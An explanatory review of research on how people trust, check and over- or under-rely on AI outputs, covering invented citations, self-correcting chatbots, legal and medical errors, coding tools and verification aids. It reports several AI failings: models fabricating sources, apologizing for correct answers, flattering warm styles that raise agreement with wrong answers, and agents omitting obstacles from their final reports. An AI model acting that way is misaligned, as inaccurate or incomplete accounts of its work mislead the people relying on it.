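A model invents a source through the same word prediction that produces its correct answers, so the cause looks more like incompetence than dishonesty. But the user sees a reference with authors, a journal and page numbers, which a person could hardly produce by an honest mistake.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, recommended careers based on a gender stereotype, or cited a journal article that did not exist. People were significantly less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after the wrong time. One participant contrasted mixing up a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up".

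Not everyone saw the fabrication as a breach of integrity. About 18% of comments on it expressed distrust, while 20% accepted that AI has limitations. Participants were not asked whether the chatbot had been dishonest, and the two errors also differed in how much trouble they could cause.

If users see an invented source as dishonest, the 2004 results suggest that denial could preserve more trust than an apology. For a chatbot, denial would mean insisting that the article exists, which would be a second falsehood. Users could disprove this by searching for the article, but many would not search. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research on robots in which denial sometimes did worse than making no attempt to repair trust.

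### When a chatbot corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. They had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their lives and described its own supposed tastes. Drew then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, each person received a correction from Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The table gives the average ratings of Drew and the average fall in belief in the false claim, both on seven-point scales.

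| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| A webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Participants rated Drew significantly higher when it corrected itself, but belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount in all three groups.

Who corrected the error may have affected whether people saw it as a mistake or a lie. When Drew corrected itself, some people described a good-faith mistake and took the correction as a sign of honesty. In the Dr. Kerry group, one person concluded that Drew had been friendly to hide a wish to lie.

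Social connection was linked to belief change only when Drew made the correction. In that group, people who reported sharing more about themselves with Drew changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was close to zero with the webpage and slightly negative with Dr. Kerry. Sharing accounts for about 15% of the variation in belief change in Drew's group. Sen and Lee also report that four ratings of the relationship together explain 82.5% of it, but judging by their statistics, that figure seems to include the average fall in belief as well, and would be nearer 30% without it. People chose how much to share, so those who already liked Drew may have shared more and listened more closely.

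Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but the experiment can't establish this because they report credibility only after the correction, and every participant saw both an error and a correction. Self-correction may have restored trust, or correction by someone else may have lowered it further. The published tests also appear to include only about 102 of the 120 participants. Each participant saw one error in one session, so the results don't show whether self-correction would still help after several mistakes.

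The higher ratings were not necessarily better calibrated. Drew was the same scripted chatbot in every group, so correcting itself did not make its next health claim more likely to be true. Yet one participant took the correction to mean that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong".

Self-correction would be better evidence from a model that did it regularly, because what matters to the user is how many errors remain:

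remaining error rate = error rate × share of errors left uncorrected

If a model gets 10% of answers wrong and corrects half of those errors unprompted, 5% of its answers remain wrong. A user who sees one correction learns that the model sometimes corrects itself, but not how often it fails to.

### When a second system makes the correction

A second system can also catch errors, and its corrections may change how much people trust both it and whoever made the error. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the choice, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student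 ended up with a valid schedule.

The error still lowered trust in the adviser on every measure. When no AI was involved, general trust averaged 84.6 out of 100 without an error and 63.9 with one, even though the adviser had corrected it. Catching the mistake did not significantly increase trust in the AI assistant, and ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three measures.

People's willingness to use the adviser again fell from 6.4 to 4.4 out of 7 when the adviser corrected the error alone, from 6.1 to 4.9 when the adviser asked the AI to check, and from 5.9 to 5.3 when the AI stepped in automatically. The differences between versions were not significant, but they do not support the idea that self-correction is always best for trust. The adviser was human and had not built rapport with the student, so the study does not test what happens when a second system corrects a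 language model.

It was reasonable for students to trust the adviser less after seeing a mistake. It was also defensible that their trust in the AI didn't change, because they had seen it correctly catch only one error and knew little about how it worked. The AI was never wrong, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a false alarm.

A student deciding whether to use the service again needs to know how often a schedule is still wrong after the AI has checked the adviser's work. If the adviser makes a mistake in 10% of schedules and the AI catches 90% of those mistakes, only 1% of schedules remain wrong. A student who judged the service only by the adviser's mistakes would rely on it too little.

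### Acknowledging, explaining, correcting and apologizing

Much of the evidence on these responses comes from robots, whose mistakes are often easy to see. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. Afterwards, the robot said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a problem, even if it could not name the cause. However, the robot also apologized in both acknowledgments, and when it named the fault, it also corrected its placing and gripping errors. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of acknowledging, explaining, correcting and apologizing.

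Apologies may improve people's feelings about a system more than their belief in its competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology improved how people felt about its communication more than it restored their belief in its ability. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) cites another robot study in which apologetic responses reduced frustration and increased trust, while explanations improved understanding. Explanations alone could seem cold, and combining them with apologies worked best.

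Ashktorab and colleagues had people choose between a simple apology, an apology with an explanation and an apology that expressed sympathy. People preferred the explanation overall, but showed no significant preference when the error was an invented article. In about 12% of the cases where people rejected an explanation, they described it as an excuse or as shifting blame. Because every option included both an apology and a correct answer, the study doesn't show whether apologizing restores trust.

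Correcting an error can restore trust better than talking about it. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. Sen and Lee cite work by Pareek and colleagues in which showing people that an AI system had improved raised trust above its original level. If the improvement is real, this kind of repair can also help people calibrate their trust, because it gives them new evidence about the system's performance.

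In research that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, but breaking a promise lowered trust more than saying nothing did. A chatbot that promises never to invent another source is likely to break that promise, because an ordinary conversation does not retrain the model.

Verbal repairs also lose their effect as errors accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after repeated errors. People had good reason to trust the robot less, because it kept making errors, but the researchers treat the result as a limit of the repairs.

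### Whether an admission or explanation is informative

An apology from a chatbot is weak evidence that it made a mistake. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to accept blame for anything a user dislikes. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the user challenges all 100. If the model apologizes for 9 of the wrong answers and 72 of the right ones, only 9 of its 81 apologies (11%) concern a real error. A user who took every apology as confirmation of an error would reject 72 right answers.

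Hill and colleagues' test shows how easily a good apology can occur without a real mistake. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its answer did not seem right, whether or not the answer contained an error. AI evaluators then scored, among other things, how well the model identified the error.

Explanations can be uninformative too. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, the chatbot's explanation for the invented article was that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is a fair general description, but it applies equally to the model's correct answers, so it does not help a user decide which other answers to doubt. An explanation that traced a wrong vacancy rate to an outdated table would be more useful, because the user could open the table and recheck any other figures taken from it. The user would still have to confirm that the table was the source,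 since a model's account of its own error can be as unfaithful as any other explanation.

A model may explain an error plausibly and still make another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet when the models were given the answers without any background information, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, compared with 33% for guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%).

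The diagnosis may well have been right, since the model did seem to associate formal writing with age. Each new session started without the earlier conversation, so the model could not apply the lesson there. But even when Lee reminded the models in advance that writers adapt their style to their readers, the three weakest, including DeepSeek V4, showed no detectable improvement. The study's three texts are too few to show how common this is. In this case, a user could have got a sensible explanation of the error and then the same wrong answer in the next conversation.

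## What do these failures do in real joint work?

The harm an error does at work depends largely on who can find it and how soon. A lawyer's opponent has a strong incentive to look up a doubtful citation, but nobody may ever compare a summary with its source. The table shows how five kinds of work typically differ.

| Work | Typical failure | Who can detect it | When the user learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
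| Summarizing | A change of tone or emphasis | Someone who reads the original | Often never |
| Law | A made-up case or quotation, or a real case that does not support the claim | Anyone who opens the case, often the opponent | Days to months after filing |
| Medicine | A plausible but wrong diagnosis or treatment | A doctor who knows the condition, or a later test | When the patient's course contradicts it, if it does |
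| Programming | Code that runs but mishandles some cases | The programmer, or a test that covers the case | Within seconds if a test fails, otherwise perhaps months |
| Tasks delegated to agents | A flawed plan, or a report that leaves out a problem | Someone who checks the actions and the result | When somebody uses the result |

### Summaries that change the tone

A summary can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose a review praises a headlamp's brightness but complains that the battery failed after two weeks. If a summary keeps only the praise, the review supports everything in it, but a shopper would get the wrong impression.

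In a study described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, Abeer Alessa and colleagues found that language models' summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. They tested Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo, all released between 2023 and 2025. Most of these models were small even for their time, so 26.5% is not an estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

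The researchers then picked examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

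This effect applies only to the most distorted summaries. If every summary with a changed sentiment moved buying intentions by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average shift across all summaries would be about 8 points. The real average is probably smaller, since most of the changes would be milder and some would go the other way. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the changed tone from the effect of reading something shorter, and people who say they would buy a headlamp may not buy one.

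Shoppers are unlikely to learn that a summary misled them. Someone whose headlamp fails after two weeks will probably blame the manufacturer, or the reviewers for not mentioning the battery. The same models also gave false answers to 60% of questions about news items that were not in their training data, but a user could have caught many of those errors with a quick search.

### Made-up citations in court

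Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced made-up material. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer, so many have no expert to check its work.

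According to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), fabricated citations are the most common problem, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent. Searching for the case name usually reveals that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts because there are so few cases.

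The trend fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The database covers only court decisions, so an error enters the count only if somebody notices it and a judge mentions it. Charlotin may still find more decisions from recent months. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, a larger share of their errors may go unnoticed.

Specialist tools that search legal databases before answering also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33%.

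### One brief from draft to sanction

A dispute over legal fees in Delaware shows how such an error can get past people who know about the risk. The lawyer who signed the plaintiffs' brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer used the tool to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself.

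The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, describes what happened next in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that nobody had properly verified the AI's output, and filed a corrected version.

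The correction removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the claims. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. That decision is about using company money for personal benefit and does not support the claim.

When the defendants pointed this out, the lawyer insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations, and in July she ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not penalize them.

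She eventually ordered him to pay $2,500. She spared the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and it had trained more than 200 employees in the ethics of using AI. His clients had won the dispute in February despite the errors.

The lawyer taught colleagues about AI, so ignorance can't explain this failure. Dividing up the work may have contributed, because he could assume that the people checking the citations had found any problems. Will's order rejects this as a defence because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing.

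People who discover such an error late may also try to hide where it came from. Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on mistakenly filing a draft and did not disclose that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty to be candid with the court. Penalties can be much heavier than in Delaware. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that the lawyer's submissions to the European Court of Human Rights cited non-existent cases and attributed invented paragraphs to real judgments.

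In court, each side has an opponent who benefits from finding its mistakes, a check that most workplaces and academic papers lack. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimates 146,932 made-up references in 2025 alone. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

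Medical advice is harder to check than a citation, because a diagnosis can fit most of the symptoms and still be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained in AI would notice such errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

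The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the model's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Ordinary recommendations | Errors in three of six |
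|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points and the share of correct main diagnoses by 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the three cases with sound recommendations, the reasoning score on the other three must have fallen by about 28 points.

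In the trial, 20 hours of training did not enable doctors to make up for bad advice, even when they could look elsewhere. The trial doesn't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice, because the comparison group had good recommendations. Some of the gap between the groups may come from losing correct help rather than from being misled. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects.

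In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations again contained errors. Physicians who also saw cues about the model's accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, so the physicians without cues could have done better with the same advice.

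### When doctors reject correct advice

Doctors who distrust a model can also miss correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, the physicians saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and runs on the model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

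Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. But in 61 of the 171 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the doctor did not adopt the right answer. In 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

The doctors therefore made both kinds of mistake at about the same rate, 36% and 35%. They lost more than three times as many right answers through underreliance as through overreliance, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. By the published counts, CORA answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer. Blind acceptance may still not be the best policy in a clinic, where one wrong treatment could do more harm than several missed improvements.

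Whether the doctors thought the citations supported CORA's answer strongly predicted what they did:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors' judgment of the citations was useful, since CORA was usually right when they thought its citations supported its answer. But they were misled when a cited passage was on the right topic but did not establish the answer. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations experimentally, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

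Nobody told the doctors whether CORA was right, so they couldn't learn which kinds of citation to doubt. Each doctor also answered every question alone before seeing CORA's answer, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time.

Earlier trials suggest that doctors can leave much of a language model's correct help unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), a randomized trial that began in November 2023, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The doctors may have rejected good advice or asked questions that did not elicit it.

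GPT-4 is now an old model, but the pattern has partly persisted. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Doctors sometimes reject good advice because they can't see what it rests on. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians were often sceptical because a model did not show how it had obtained the evidence for its conclusion. This fits Chanda and colleagues' finding that participants adopted few of the correct answers that lacked a supporting citation. Their caution was sensible given what they could see, but it led them to miss 33 right answers.

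### Why programmers use tools they distrust

Faulty generated code often runs and gives sensible results but mishandles a case such as an empty file or a leap year. In the 2025 survey of software developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% named solutions that were "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% said debugging generated code took too much time.

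The survey also found that the share of developers who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Different people answer each year, so these figures do not show that individual programmers used the tools more while trusting them less.

Programmers can reasonably use a tool they distrust if they can find and fix its errors quickly. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function by hand. A model drafts it in 5 minutes, testing takes 10, and repairing a faulty draft takes 30. If half the drafts are faulty, using the model takes 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 minutes on average. If every draft were faulty, it would take 45 minutes, so even a programmer who expected an error every time would save 15 minutes by using the model.

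Trust in Lee and See's sense matters less to a programmer who tests the model's code, because testing reduces the harm an undetected error could do. Trust matters more where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it can with a long legal argument.

Using a tool more can lower trust in it, because daily users see more of its errors and may give it harder tasks. Sceptics may also start using a tool because their employer or colleagues expect it. Use is growing in law too, despite the publicity about false citations. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

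Programmers do check much of the code a model gives them, at least when they know the project well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software they had worked on for years. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of generated code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

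The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The mistaken estimates matter more here because they suggest that even people who reject most of a tool's suggestions can misjudge how much it helps them. The study does not show how many of the rejected suggestions were correct, so some rejections may have been underreliance.

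People seem to need quick feedback to adjust their reliance. Failed tests give programmers that feedback, but only on the cases the tests cover. If a programmer writes tests for a date function without thinking of leap years, the tests may all pass, and the error may first appear on 29 February.

### Plans and reports from agents

When a model acts as an agent, the user can check its plan beforehand, its actions while it works, and the result afterwards. Earlier checks can prevent more harm, but a plan shows only what the agent intends to do. A plan to find a flight, compare prices and book the cheapest looks sensible even if the agent then searches for flights on the wrong date.

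In He and colleagues' experiment with simulated errands, letting people edit the agent's plan and step in while it worked helped them fix errors. But being involved took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse, and if the plan had been sound, they had relied on the agent too little.

People who delegate larger tasks often skip the plan and the actions and read only the agent's final report, so they may not learn about problems it omits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce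 these omissions.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to average the vacancy rates of twelve cities from a folder of reports. One report is missing, so the agent averages the other eleven and writes that it has calculated the average from the reports in the folder. The statement is true and the arithmetic is correct, but the analyst would have to count the files to discover that the average leaves out a city.

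The analyst in this example is judging the report rather than the work, so an agent that mentions fewer problems can seem more reliable without doing better work. If an agent meets obstacles in 10 of 100 tasks and mentions 8 of them, the user sees 92 reports without a problem. If it mentions only 5, the user sees 95 such reports, and the number of unmentioned problems rises from 2 to 5.

Feedback on such an omission usually comes from whoever uses the result next, who may not know an agent produced it. If a colleague asks months later why the average excludes a city, the analyst may no longer remember which task the figure came from. An error found this way may never affect how much the analyst trusts the agent.

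Checking every action would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the reason for delegating. A user can more easily check that the result contains everything it should, such as all twelve cities in the list. This only catches omissions that the user can anticipate.

### How workers decide what to check

Most evidence on how people check outputs at work is self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of language model users, 38% said they always verified the information they received, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they did not check at all. Yet some who said they always verified outputs also admitted relying on summaries uncritically.

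This exception is risky. People may think of verification as looking up facts, and of a summary as a shorter version of a text they already have. A distorted summary is also among the errors they are least likely to discover by accident.

Other surveys suggest that checking is less common. Ryser and colleagues cite an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI output, and only 27% did in Germany, where most of their own participants lived. They recruited participants partly through their university, which may have attracted careful users, and asked about hallucinations before asking about checking, which may have encouraged careful answers.

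About a quarter of the participants said they checked more when an error would have worse consequences. One person checked information for a university essay but not for everyday questions. This resembles the rule for when checking is worth the effort, although people rarely know how likely an error is.

Other participants checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. This saves time and will catch some absurd errors but few plausible ones. One participant checked more when an error would matter more, when the answer seemed less logical, and when they knew too little to judge it. The last condition helps most with plausible errors, because it depends on what the user knows rather than on how the answer sounds.

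Some people responded to errors by using the model less. One participant went back to ordinary web searches for information. Five people had never used a language model, and mistrust was among their reasons. The survey can't show whether these people missed correct answers or avoided wrong ones, because it did not test the answers they would have received.

Confidence may also affect how much thought people put into a task. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. The workers reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves. They also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving a problem to fitting the AI's answer into their work.

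The data are also self-reported, and the correlation does not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. People may think less about easy tasks and also, with good reason, expect the AI to do well on them.

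## What helps people check outputs and reject wrong ones?

A good remedy for overreliance should lower people's acceptance of wrong outputs more than their acceptance of right ones. A user who rejected everything a model wrote would never accept an error, but would also get no help from the model.

A remedy can pass this test and still do more harm than good when errors are rare. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of wrong outputs by 20 percentage points and of right ones by 5. If 5 of 100 outputs are wrong, users will reject one more wrong output and about five more right ones. That might be acceptable for legal citations but not for restaurant recommendations. The warning also does less harm if users look up the outputs they doubt instead of discarding them.

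### Whether access to other sources is enough

Surveys of checking rely on what people say they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Beside each question were a chatbot's answer, with links, and a button that opened a Google search. People could also use any other source. The chatbot was wrong half the time.

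Participants still overrelied on the chatbot even though they could all check its answers. The odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Some of this gap reflects help from the chatbot's correct answers rather than overreliance, but the study couldn't separate the two because it had no group without a chatbot.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer itself. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked wrong answers and right ones. They visited websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion made them reject right answers as well as wrong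 ones.

People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, one question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The correct answer was 2009, when France recognized it as a right. A page about Estonia would have seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer.

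People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to verify answers. But these people did no better on questions where they used the tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from differences between people rather than from the tools.

The researchers also treat constant checking as a sign of underreliance. Checking takes time, but someone who checks a correct answer and then accepts it has not under-relied. The participants may have checked more than most people do, because they knew they were being recorded and because many others had dropped out when asked to install the extension.

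Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also multiplied the odds that they agreed with a right answer by about 1.9, though this effect just missed significance (p = 0.057). The researchers emphasize the result for wrong answers because only that one was significant. Since the two effects were nearly the same size, warmth seems to make people more likely to agree in general, and a cooler style would probably reduce agreement with right answers about as much as with wrong ones. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided what to trust, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

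### What people catch when they see search results

People recognize errors better when they can see search results. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were accurate, three contained subtle fabrications (minor hallucinations) and three contained obvious ones (major hallucinations). One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

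| Average accuracy rating | Accurate answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's belief in both kinds of hallucination without lowering their belief in accurate answers. When people ran their own searches, their belief in accurate answers rose. Searching therefore helped people judge which answers to believe, but the study did not measure whether they would have used the answers.

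People caught major hallucinations more reliably than minor ones. With search results, the average rating for major hallucinations fell below the midpoint of 3, while the rating for minor ones stayed around 3.4. People still leaned toward believing the minor ones, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

These results are compatible with those of Yazan and colleagues, whose participants could skip the search and often saw misleading pages. Searching seems to help when people do it and the pages they find are accurate.

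Searching takes time, and it lowered people's overall rating of the model from 3.55 out of 5 without search results to about 3.3 with them. The lower rating was deserved, since two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications.

### General warnings

A general warning that a model can be wrong doesn't identify specific errors, but it can make people slightly less likely to believe them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated 18 answers, and about half of them saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered belief in minor and major hallucinations but had no significant effect on belief in accurate answers. The effect was small. The researchers estimated that the warning's different effects on the three kinds of answer accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, while the kind of answer itself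 accounted for 59%. People who saw the warning clicked "dislike" more often, but they liked and shared answers about as often as people who didn't see it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a warning with two other measures. In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw advice with highlights on words with high model uncertainty. A third group saw an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to advice that differed from their first answer.

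| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

The reminder did best, because people followed wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often, and it added little time. But the evidence for it is weak. When the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, no measure significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. Of the 12 comparisons of this balance across both tasks, only the reminder's result on the logic questions was significant (p = 0.04). With that many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

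A warning may also stop working once people get used to it. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice each, while a regular chatbot user may see a similar notice thousands of times.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting is meant to direct users' attention to the claims most likely to be wrong, and people like it. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of one technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of the answer was wrong, and a Wikipedia passage with the correct facts appeared beside it. The employees rated the plain answer and then six versions that used colours or numerical scores to mark how well each word or phrase matched the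 passage.

Average trust in the model rose from 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer to between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked versions. Three of the six designs also made the answer seem easier to check. The best of these, which highlighted only the doubtful words, raised the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 4.88. But more people preferred marks on whole phrases to marks on single words.

Numbered references and highlighted source passages were less useful. They raised trust to 3.40 and 3.23, but lowered the rating for ease of checking to 3.81. Some people found the designs overwhelming or distracting.

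The study measured people's impressions, not whether they caught errors. Do and colleagues suggest that the marks helped people calibrate their trust, because the 17 people who first rated the answer as fairly accurate then trusted the model less, while the others trusted it more. But this might have happened without the marks, since people who start with an unusually high or low rating often move toward the middle when asked again. The researchers had written the answer and assigned the marks by hand, so the marks were always right.

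In practice, highlighting depends on a program that detects likely errors, so it helps only if that program is accurate. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 5 of them false, and the program flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. On average, it flags 4 false claims and 9.5 true ones, and misses 1 false claim. Only about 30% of the flagged claims are false, because the report contains far more true claims than false ones.

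What this does for users depends on how they respond to the flags:

- A user who deletes every flagged claim removes 4 errors but also loses 9.5 true claims.
- A user who checks every flagged claim, at two minutes each, finds 4 of the 5 errors in 27 minutes. Checking all 100 claims would take 200 minutes.
- A user who treats unmarked claims as verified accepts the remaining error, perhaps with more confidence than before.

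If the detector flagged only 1% of true claims, about 80% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged 10% of both true and false claims, the highlights would give no information about which claims were false, and people who trusted them would mostly waste their time checking true claims.

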